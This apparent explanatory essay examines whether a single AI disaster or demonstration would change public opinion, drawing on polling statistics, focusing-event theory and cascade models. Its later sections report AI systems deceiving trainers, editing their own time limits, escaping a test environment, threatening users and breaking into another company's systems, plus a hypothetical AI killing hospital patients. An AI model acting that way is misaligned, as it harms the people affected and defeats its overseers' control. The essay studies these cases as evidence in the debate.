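# Events that could change public opinion on AI, and whether forecasters see them coming

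## What counts as a change in public opinion, and how it is measured

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is the distribution of views about AI among a country's people. Pollsters estimate it by asking samples of adults fixed questions. Researchers and campaigners disagree about how it will change. Some expect one striking event, such as a demonstration of AI's abilities or an accident it causes, to change opinion within weeks. Others expect slow movement, or think an event will have little effect unless people already know how to interpret it. Forecasters have quantified some of these expectations. To test any of them, we must first decide what would count as a change and know how small a change a poll can detect.

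### Three tests for a watershed

A watershed event is one that is followed by a large, fast and lasting change in public opinion on a subject. The change has to be at least larger than the polls' random error. It also has to come within weeks or a few months, since a drift of two points a year needs no event to explain it. None of these tests has an official threshold, so calling something a watershed means little without figures, such as a shift of ten points within two months that is still there a year later.

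A shift can pass two of the tests and fail the other. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and its *Most Important Problem* page gives the share naming an economic problem since 2001. That share fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% in October, after the attacks of 11 September. The drop was big and quick, but the share was back at 40% by February 2002. During the financial crisis, it climbed from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009 and did not fall below half until September 2013. That rise was big and lasting, but it took thirteen months and followed a worsening recession, so it is hard to attribute to any one event.

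How long a shift must last to count as a change in public opinion is a judgement. In the month after the 2001 attacks, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, and in August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). Almost no shift in opinion would count if it had to last twenty-five years. Requiring it to last a year or two is more useful, though it means nobody can say three weeks after an event that it has changed public opinion.

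### Attitude and salience

Attitude is whether people say AI is good or bad, safe or dangerous, when a pollster asks. Salience is how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, whatever their attitude to it. Salience is relative because, as the politics site Good Authority puts it, people have limited time and mental bandwidth.

Attitude and salience can change separately, as an invented example shows. In March a pollster asks 1,000 people whether AI is dangerous and what the country's most important problem is. Of these, 600 call AI dangerous and 10 name it as the top problem. In April an AI system knocks out a hospital network for two days. In May the pollster asks another 1,000 people the same questions, and 600 still call AI dangerous, but 90 name it as the top problem. Attitude has not changed, while salience is nine times as high. The reverse could also happen. A year of bad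 news could raise the number who call AI dangerous from 600 to 700, while the number who name it as the top problem stays at 10 because people worry more about rents and a war.

The second figure matters to legislators. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, note that policymakers decide what to focus on partly by looking at which problems the public ranks highest. Public worry about AI could therefore grow steadily without giving policymakers much reason to act, if people still rank other problems higher.

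However, the usual measure of salience, the most-important-problem question, mixes two things. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that it combines the importance of an issue with the degree to which it is a problem, meaning the distance between what a person wants and what they have. He treats an "important problem" as the product of the two, and each person names the issue with the highest product. For example, on made-up scales of 0 to 10, a woman who gives AI an importance of 6 and a problem level of 4, which makes 24, and gives inflation 5 and 7, which makes 35, names inflation. If prices then settle and her problem level for inflation drops to 4, its product falls to 20 and she names AI instead, even though neither AI nor her view of it has changed.

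Pollsters have tried asking people for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem". Jennings and Wlezien compared the answers in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (2011) and found them very similar. They concluded that nobody yet had a good measure of importance by itself.

### How Gallup asks the question and sorts the answers

Gallup's interviewers ask by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offer no list of answers. For the April 2026 round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults from April 1 to 15, dialling landline and mobile numbers at random. It then weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, education, party and several other traits.

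Gallup sorts the free answers into about fifty categories, none of which is specific to AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about smartphones. An answer that AI will take people's jobs might be counted under "unemployment/jobs" instead. The technology category could therefore overstate or understate concern about AI.

Gallup rounds shares to whole percentages and prints an asterisk when at least one person gave an answer but fewer than 0.5% of the sample did. In a sample of 1,001, that means about five people or fewer. From October 2025 to September 2026, the figure for technology was an asterisk or 1% every month. One more respondent can change an asterisk to 1%, so a headline saying that concern about technology has "appeared" in the poll may be based on one telephone interview.

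People may also name more than one problem, so the April 2026 answers add up to 134%. The economic categories add up to 37 points, but Gallup's combined figure for economic problems is 32%, presumably because it counts a person who names both inflation and jobs only once. To compare polls in which people gave different numbers of answers, some researchers rescale the answers to total 100%. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023), in *Gallup's Most Important Problem Data Codebook*, divide each share by the poll's total, so 40% in a poll whose answers sum to 150% becomes about 27%. Wlezien objects that this makes issues seem to crowd each other out more than they do. If people start giving more answers, an issue's rescaled share falls even when just as many people name it as before. For a category as small as technology, it is safer to use Gallup's own figures, which are shares of people.

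### Margin of error, for one poll and for two

Ask the same question twice on the same day, of two different samples, and the results will differ a little. The margin of error is the range within which a result would usually fall if the pollster repeated the poll with another sample; Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room". For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people it is

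$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, as ABC News' *Sampling Error* explains. If a pollster drew a hundred such samples and put this margin around each result, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true share. With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 points.

For a change between two polls that figure is too small, because both polls have wobbled. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, points out that nearly all polls report only the margin for a single result. The margin for the difference between two independent samples is

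$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In an invented example, 40% of 1,000 people say AI is dangerous before an AI accident, and 43% of another 1,000 say so afterwards. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.000240 + 0.000245, or 0.022, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. The measured rise is 3 points, so the real change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not moved at all, polls of this size would still show a gap of 3 points or more in either direction about 17% of the time. The pollster would need roughly 2,070 people in each poll to distinguish a 3-point rise from chance.

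These formulas usually understate the error because they assume simple random samples, which most polls are not, as *Practical guidance on calculating sampling error in election polls* warns. Pollsters reach too many people from some groups and too few from others, and correct for this by giving some answers more weight. Weighting makes the sample more representative but less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can have a large effect on the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance (the squared error). It is roughly 1 plus the square of the standard deviation of the weights, when the weights average 1.

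YouGov's *Seriousness of National Problems* (2025) shows how weighting increases the margin of error. The survey had 1,100 respondents, and its weights had a standard deviation of 0.852, which gives a design effect of about 1.73. The simple formula gives a margin of 3.0 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 1.73 gives 3.9, the margin YouGov reported. Langer Research warns in its online calculator, *MoE Machine*, that many published polls leave out the design effect. Gallup includes it, which is why its margin for 1,001 people is 4 points rather than 3.

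If both polls have a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the hypothetical change grows from 4.3 to 5.6 points, and a gap of 3 points or more would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

Small percentages have smaller margins of error. In the share of people naming technology as the most important problem in Gallup's polls, a rise from 1% to 2% could be chance, but a rise from 1% to 3% would probably be real, even after accounting for weighting. The margin-of-error formula is only approximate so close to zero. A 2-point move can therefore reflect a real change on this question, even though a move of the same size could be chance on a question about whether AI is dangerous.

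Repeated comparisons also produce false alarms. At 95% confidence, about one comparison in twenty will look like a real change even if opinion has not changed. A pollster who asks one question every month makes twelve month-to-month comparisons a year, so can expect about 0.6 false alarms. Anyone who searches twenty questions for the effect of an event will very likely find an apparent one, even if the event had no effect.

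### Why differently worded questions do not make a trend

None of these formulas accounts for the wording of the question. In April 2026, 36% of Americans rated unemployment "a very big problem", according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). In the same month, 2% named unemployment or jobs when Gallup asked for the most important problem. For inflation, the figures were 66% and 11%. These results are compatible because Pew listed the problems and let people rate as many as they liked "very big", whereas Gallup's respondents had to come up with a problem themselves and rank it above the rest. A difference between one pollster's January figure and the other's June figure would therefore reflect the change of question.

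Much smaller differences matter too. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues gave 906 Americans one of four wordings. Asked Gallup's question about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. It was 25%, more than for any other issue, when the question asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions of the economy or unemployment fell from 49% to 10% across the same four versions. Because the wordings were assigned at random, they must have produced the difference. A telephone survey that November found similar results, with 2% naming global warming or the environment under the standard wording and 21% under the last.

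Gallup's question is about "this country today", but many of the dangers people associate with AI lie in the future and are not confined to one country. People could therefore worry a good deal about what is coming even if few name AI in their answers. It is still the right question for tracking change, as long as answers are compared only with earlier ones that the same pollster collected using the same question and method.

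### Why a change after an event may have another cause

Even if the shift is real and the wording has stayed the same, the event may not have caused it. If the share of people who call AI dangerous has risen by one point a month for a year, another point in the month after an accident is just the trend continuing. Something else that happened in the same weeks may also have caused the shift. On the most-important-problem question, AI can also gain because other issues fade, as in the example of the woman who stopped worrying about inflation. Wlezien found signs of such trade-offs in Gallup data from 1945 to 2000, where economic and foreign-policy mentions tended to move in opposite directions, though the pattern was clear only before 1973.

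The timing of interviews also makes changes in opinion harder to measure. Gallup's April interviews ran for two weeks, so if an accident had happened midway through, the poll would have mixed people who had heard the news with people who had not. Better evidence comes from several polls before an event and several after it, which show the earlier trend, or from experiments that randomly assign who sees the news. Experiments provide much stronger evidence of cause, but they measure the effect on people who are made to pay attention.

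### How forecasts are scored

A forecast about opinion can be a probability, for example a 20% chance that more than half of Americans will call AI dangerous in a given poll by a given date. The commonest way to score it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does, while a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is $b$ but reports $p$ has an expected score of $b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = b$, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The same formula can score prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, by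 treating a price of 20 cents on the dollar as a 20% forecast.

The score on one forecast reveals little, because events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five. A large set of forecasts can show whether events given a 20% chance happened about that often, which forecasters call calibration, and whether the average score beats a simple benchmark. The usual benchmark is the base rate, or how often similar events have happened before.

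To predict how much opinion will change, forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the result is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. (Reports on forecasting panels also use "median" for the middle answer in the group.) The score is the distance between the median and the result. Suppose 40% of people call AI dangerous, a forecaster predicts 46%, and the next poll shows 43%. Her error is 3 points, the same as that of a forecaster who predicted no change, even though she got the direction right. The poll's margin of error is also at least 3 points, so it would be rash to rank either forecaster above the other on one result. Many forecasters add a range to the median, and a 90% range should contain the result nine times in ten.

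Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some other event happens first, are the most relevant to watershed events and the hardest to check. For example, a forecast of how opinion would move after an AI accident can't be scored if no accident happens. If one does happen and opinion moves as predicted, the forecaster scores well, even though the accident may not have caused the change.

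## The view that one striking event will turn the public

### A Chernobyl-scale disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has passed on the bluntest version of this view. He told NDTV that the chief executive of an AI company, whom he does not name, thought the outlook so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. The comparison is with the 1986 explosion at a Soviet nuclear power station.

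An interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), gives the reasoning. AI companies are in an arms race, and none can pull out without being overtaken. Only governments can end the race, and the executive doubts they will regulate effectively without a disaster. Russell's own disaster scenarios include cyberattacks and a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession.

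Russell does not think governments should wait for such an event. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he called it "a total dereliction of duty" to let companies gamble with everyone's lives.

The executive's remark is second-hand and is about governments, but others make the claim about the public. An online commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* asked what event would "immediately change public attitude", and suggested talking home robots that people find unnerving or an "AI Chernobyl" such as an AI-driven virus attack on a nuclear power station.

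The strongest version of this view combines the two claims. Most warnings about AI concern harms that have not happened yet, so people can put off deciding what they think, and politicians gain little by acting. A disaster would show everyone the same harm on the same day. Voters would then demand a response, and governments could impose on all companies the restraint that none can risk alone. Many people who write about AI governance hope that a "warning shot" would be enough. This is an AI failure or demonstration that falls short of catastrophe but could persuade people that greater danger lies ahead.

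### Why sudden harm gets attention

Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how disasters put problems on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book that described policymaking as three streams. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem stream as the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream as proposed solutions, and the politics stream as the parties in power, interest groups and the national mood. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) explains that the streams flow independently. When they join, advocates have a window to get a proposal onto the agenda. People who expect an AI warning shot therefore want draft laws ready before it comes.

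Statistics about a problem are often not enough to open a policy window. Kingdon thought that problems usually need a push, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad. In his own narrower definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote from his 1997 book, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

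To see why these features matter, suppose AI-run fraud empties 100,000 bank accounts across a country over ten years. That is about 27 a day, and each is a private misfortune. Officials and banks see the trend first in their data and have years to decide how to present it. If the fraud instead empties 100,000 accounts at one bank in one night, the victims can all name the same cause, reporters know where to go, and nobody has had time to prepare a reassuring explanation. Advocates of regulation also gain an example that everyone has heard of.

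Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. After the bank fraud, a consumer group might blame AI in general while the industry blamed one bank's security, and the fraud itself would not determine which of them the public believed.

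Researchers disagree about what counts as a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the COVID-19 pandemic a prime example. DeLeo and colleagues say it doesn't meet the definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. But they accept that figures can worsen fast enough to have much the same effect as a sudden shock, and cite the 2014 Ebola epidemic as an example. A run of AI incidents within a few months might therefore have a similar effect to a single event.

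The word "potential" in Birkland's definition matters because many disasters never produce much political mobilisation, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that one-off events tend not to open a policy window, which more often opens as experience of a problem accumulates. This weakens the case for expecting a single AI disaster to turn the public.

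The attention may not last. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, in which an event brings "alarmed discovery" and interest then declines as people see what solutions would cost. Birkland accepts that concern rises suddenly, but thinks an event can leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But a law can outlast public interest in the disaster that led to it, so a lasting law does not show that opinion changed for good. This research also tends to measure attention by what newspapers print and legislators say, so it better supports predictions about how prominent an issue AI will become than about people's attitudes to it.

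### Fire alarms and common knowledge

People may also notice a danger and do nothing because nobody else is reacting. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, opened his October 2017 essay with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation was that each student wanted to avoid looking panicky and took the others' calm faces as a sign that nothing was wrong.

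A fire alarm is supposed to break this deadlock. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But it creates common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Anyone can then leave without embarrassment. By analogy, an AI event could change people's behaviour even if it taught them nothing new, as long as they all knew that the others had seen it too.

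Yudkowsky himself expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He argues that people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. After each new achievement, sceptics can again say that the task was easier for machines than people had thought.

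Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will reliably signal that AGI is close, because inventors have misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but he flew in 1903. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. He also argues that the tests researchers have proposed for AGI being close, such as knowing how to build it with current tools, can be met only when it is nearly here or has arrived. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

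Past milestones give Yudkowsky's argument some support. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test and the creation of art as achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed all of them, and most people have not concluded that AGI is imminent. However, Yudkowsky's argument is about signs that AGI is near. An accident can persuade people that AI is dangerous even if it gives them no evidence about when AGI will arrive, so his argument is stronger against the view that a demonstration will turn the public than against the view that a disaster will.

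Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that even real fire alarms work this way. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm also ringing. The person on her own got up to investigate, but those surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. These are anecdotes, but if people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, they cannot conclude from hearing one that everybody now thinks it is acceptable to leave.

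Grace suggests that an alarm may help more modestly, by giving people who are already worried something to point to besides their own judgement. She compares it to a friend in the room who is willing to say, "this is smoke". An AI accident could do the same for people who are uneasy about AI but have kept quiet.

Grace accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but thinks this slows the growth of concern without stopping it. In her account, evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She is agnostic about whether an alarm for AGI will ever come, but thinks a group can correct its opinion without one. If she is right, concern could rise in polls for years with no single event to explain it.

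### Hidden opinion and cascades

An event can also change what people say without changing what they think. The economist Timur Kuran developed a model of this to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran recalls that a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

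Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly supporting something other than what one privately prefers. People gain from siding with the stronger party, and they also suffer from misrepresenting themselves. Let $x$ be how far a person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let $S$ be the share of people she expects to support it openly. She comes out for the opposition when

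$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x)$$

$F$ and $f$ are the social rewards of backing the opposition and the government, and each rises with that side's support. $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest, which rises as what she says gets closer to what she thinks. Kuran doesn't specify the exact functions. If every reward rises one for one, with the same starting level on both sides, the condition reduces to $S > 1 - x$. A person whose private preference is 0.7 will then speak out once she expects more than 30% of people to do so.

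That 30% is her threshold. Granovetter (1978) had used the idea to describe riots, defining a threshold as the proportion of the group a person must see join in before they do too. He called those with a threshold of zero "instigators".

To apply this to AI, imagine an office of ten people who all privately think AI is dangerous. Each will say so at work only after hearing a certain number of colleagues say it first. The table gives those numbers for four versions of the office.

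| Situation | How many others each person must hear first | How many end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| After an event that emboldens one person | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Same event, with one colleague slightly more cautious | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| Bigger event, with the same cautious colleague | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

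Before the event, everyone in the ten-person office is waiting for someone else to speak, so a visitor would conclude that nobody there worries about AI. Then an AI accident lowers one person's threshold from 1 to 0, meaning she no longer needs to hear anyone else before she speaks. Once she does, the colleague who needed to hear one person speaks too, then the one who needed to hear two, and so on until all ten have spoken.

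In the third row, one colleague needs to hear four people instead of three. The first three speak as before, but everyone else needs to hear at least four, so the cascade stops. The change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

The fourth row is the best argument for expecting a disaster to turn the public where a lesser incident fails. If a shock is large enough to lower everyone's threshold by one, the gap in thresholds no longer stops the spread, and all ten people speak even with the cautious colleague present.

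In the model, the change can also last. Suppose that a year later people have forgotten the accident and the first speaker's threshold is back at 1. She still hears nine colleagues saying that AI is dangerous, so she keeps saying it.

Kuran's model suggests that cascades are hard to forecast. The offices in the second and third rows are almost identical, and nobody could tell them apart with an ordinary survey, yet one ends with ten people speaking and the other with three. Kuran argues that after a cascade, so many hidden grievances come into the open that the outcome looks inevitable. The trigger can also be tiny. He gives influential people more weight in the model, so a respected scientist or senator who spoke out could matter as much as an accident.

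Others have built on the theory. Brewminate's *Why Social Movements Seem to Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) uses preference falsification and differing thresholds to help explain the #MeToo movement. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations of Kuran's model to try to explain why political cascades are possible but rare.

The model's first assumption, that many people are hiding their opinion, is doubtful for AI. Iranians who opposed the Shah risked punishment by his secret police, but in most workplaces an American who calls AI dangerous risks mild disapproval at worst. The risk may be greater inside AI companies or in politics, where a cascade could happen with little change in the general public's views.

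### What the polls should show if the view is right

If one event can turn the public, polls should show a watershed, meaning a large shift in opinion that can be dated to the event and lasts a year or more. Several pollsters should find it independently.

The mechanisms would produce different changes, so polls could help show which was at work. If focusing-event theory is right, the share of people naming AI as the country's most important problem should rise first, along with news coverage and speeches in Congress. Attitudes toward AI might hardly change, and attention to it could fall again unless further events followed. If the common-knowledge explanation is right, the biggest change should be in respondents' estimates of how many other people are worried, which few polls ask about.

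If people already worry about AI but hide it, an anonymous online survey should find widespread concern before the event and little change after it, because Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Concern expressed to live interviewers might rise, and public statements of concern by politicians, executives and employees should increase most. A large jump in concern in anonymous surveys would mean that people had changed their minds, which Kuran's model is not meant to explain.

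The single-event view would be weakened if concern climbed steadily with no event behind it, as Grace's account allows, if a widely reported accident left the polls unchanged, or if a jump in concern faded within months. After any of these, a believer could still say that the event was too small. Birkland's and Kuran's theories would not rule that out, because neither gives a way to tell in advance how large an event must be to change opinion. To make the view testable, its holders would have to say before an event which kinds of accident or demonstration they expect to move opinion, and by how much.

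## The views that no single event will be enough

Many people who worry about AI think it would be a mistake to count on a disaster to change public opinion. Some of them believe an event changes opinion only if people already know how to interpret it, so its effect depends on how well campaigners have prepared the public. A single event could still matter a great deal on this view. Others think people form their views of AI from what it does to their jobs, their children's schoolwork and their electricity bills, and soon get used to each new thing it can do. If so, a single event would matter little even if everyone understood it.

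### Confusion as the default result

Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) argues for preparation. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. She imagines a scenario in which several thousand people die after an AI that controls the machines in intensive care units decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead.

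In her story, the news comes out one hospital at a time. The AI has killed in different ways in different places, so one hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update. Lawyers choose whichever explanation protects their clients. Journalists write about the poor state of hospital technology, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some people debate whether hospitals should have kept such patients alive. People worry less the next time they hear of something similar, because they have heard it before.

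Elmore chose a deadly disaster whose cause is hard to find. It would not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires the public and policymakers to learn what happened at almost the same time. If AI-driven lorries instead rammed a crowd on live television, people would suspect AI within minutes, though they might still blame hackers.

According to Elmore, a warning shot works when people learn something they already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. They must also recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example, writing that "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". She knew that many linguists thought a machine would need built-in grammar to talk like a person, and that ChatGPT's developers had not given it any. When she saw it hold a conversation, she concluded that AI would surpass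 humans in her lifetime, left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US months later.

Millions of people saw the same program and used it to write emails. This fits Elmore's argument, but she probably differed from them in other ways besides preparation.

Elmore also lists warning shots that failed. AI safety researchers had agreed, she says, that catching an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic found such behaviour, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant. They had the same argument when AI passed versions of the Turing test. Stefan Torges, commenting on Elmore's essay, doubts that either event was a shock in the political-science sense. He thinks ChatGPT was one, and that it prompted a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. His objection seems right, since most people never heard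 of the Anthropic experiment, so their lack of reaction is little evidence of how prepared they were.

Elmore advises teaching people a general view of AI's dangers. If they have heard only one scenario, they may not recognise a disaster that takes another form.

### What an event would have to do

People who favour a halt to AI development have suggested further conditions for an event to change public opinion. The harm must be vivid, sudden and surprising. The public must blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly, and react by wanting less AI. To change policy too, the event must come early enough, and somebody must have a workable proposal ready.

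A pandemic caused by a virus that someone designed with AI would be vivid, sudden and probably surprising, but people might never blame AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI's help may not look different from a natural one. The culprit's conversations with a chatbot could show that AI was involved, unless the company had deleted them or the culprit had run the AI on their own computer. Even if everyone knew AI was involved, they might want more AI to help find a vaccine.

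A cyberattack could also fail to change public opinion on AI. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the resulting pipeline shutdown caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States. If AI carried out a similar attack, drivers would notice the shortages but might blame a foreign government, and AI companies would offer their products as the best defence.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that such an AI is unlikely to make clumsy mistakes that leave humans time to react, so a disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker AI. People might then respond to that disaster without doing anything about superintelligence.

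*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is more hopeful. It says that catching an AI in a flagrantly harmful act would be enough if the AI was technically impressive and clearly misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend. An AI that sometimes wrote insecure code, or talked about escaping when prompted, would probably be too weak a warning. But politicians, military leaders and the public might find different demonstrations persuasive.

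Suppose an accident has a 70% chance of meeting each of the five conditions that concern opinion (vivid, sudden, surprising, blamed on AI, and followed by a wish for less of it). If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all five is $0.7^5$, or 17%. With ten such accidents, the chance that at least one meets all five is about 84%. The 84% figure assumes that the tenth accident is as likely to shock people as the first, which anyone who thinks people get used to AI would dispute.

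### Whether people need a disaster, and what preparation could achieve

Some people who want to slow AI down say the public doesn't need a disaster to become concerned about it. They argue that concern has grown for years without one, and that most people would care if the issue got their attention. Widespread job losses, a public statement by experts or a fairly harmless incident might be enough to do that. They also think AI differs from the risks that governments have ignored until people died, because a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians. Leaders who understood this, they argue, would treat it like the threat of war. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments recognised their power before anyone had detonated one.

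The history of nuclear weapons is a weak precedent for public opinion on AI. The public learned of the bomb from Hiroshima, after leaders had been briefed in secret. The first governments to understand its power responded by trying to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on the terms.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a middle position. It says that a partial failure of AI is now more plausible than early writers on AI safety assumed. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced might make a clumsy bid for power before it can succeed. AI's abilities are also uneven, so a model might overestimate itself. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two readers commented that the incident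 seemed to be the kind of event the essay had described.

According to the essay, the response to such an event could be good or bad, and preparation might affect which it is. This is its answer both to optimists, who might think preparation is unnecessary because the event will alert people to the danger anyway, and to pessimists, who might think it is pointless because institutions will fail whatever happens. A frightened country could restrain its AI companies, or it could race to build stronger AI before its rivals, much as the United States spent heavily on science and education after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Deciding beforehand how to respond to a given event could protect people from panic and self-serving reasoning later.

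However, people can't influence every uncertain result, as with a coin toss. The argument holds only if campaigners' work changes how the public responds, and neither this essay nor Elmore's provides evidence that it does. The essay acknowledges that preparation also carries a risk, because people waiting for a warning shot have an incentive to exaggerate weak evidence. If they do so too often, the public may stop listening.

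### Slow accumulation and getting used to AI

People who expect gradual change point to how most people encounter AI. An illustrator loses commissions, a teacher finds that half the class has handed in essays written by a chatbot, and a family near a new data centre gets a higher electricity bill. These things happen on different days and few make national news, but each person has first-hand evidence and tells friends about it.

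If such experiences raised the share of people who call AI dangerous by half a point a month, starting from 40%, two consecutive monthly polls of 1,000 people could not detect the change, because the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 points. After two years the share would be 52%, without having changed noticeably on any one day.

Experience can also make people less worried. Someone who has planned her meals with a chatbot for a year without problems may give that experience more weight than a report of an accident in another country. The accumulation view is therefore better at predicting how fast opinion will change than in which direction.

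New abilities may not shock people for long either. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, discusses two incidents that alarmed some people online. In one, an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese start-up Sakana to write computer-science papers ran out of time and edited its own code to remove the limit. Alexander quotes Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case and explained that the program worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix, so it was no surprise that the model removed the time limit.

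In the other incident, OpenAI asked its model o1, nicknamed Strawberry, to hack into a protected file but set up the test incorrectly, so the file was out of reach. The model got into a part of the computer it should not have been able to use and created a new test environment containing the file. OpenAI called this benign but said it had elements of power-seeking.

Alexander says that in 2010 it was easy to describe a dangerous AI. It would lie to users, do things its creators didn't want, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these, and each time there was a dull explanation. Tests of intelligence, like chess before them, stopped seeming to require intelligence once AI could pass them. In the 2010s several AI scientists said that a machine without true understanding would never solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with ambiguous pronouns,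 but then a language model did. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He thinks any one advance tends to look like a mere trick, and only the whole series looks impressive.

His evidence is mostly about scientists, philosophers and people who follow AI closely, and he cites no polls. People also had good reason not to worry about Sakana's program, since it had only fixed an error and hurt nobody. They would find it harder to get used to an AI that had emptied their bank accounts.

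Near misses can even reduce concern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern recalls that people found this funny because Sydney could not carry out its threats. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and its fans made memes and songs about it. Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents, in which staff see that errors have no consequences and conclude that the danger was exaggerated. If the public reacts the same way, a series of small AI failures could leave people less ready to respond to a large one.

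### The issue-attention cycle

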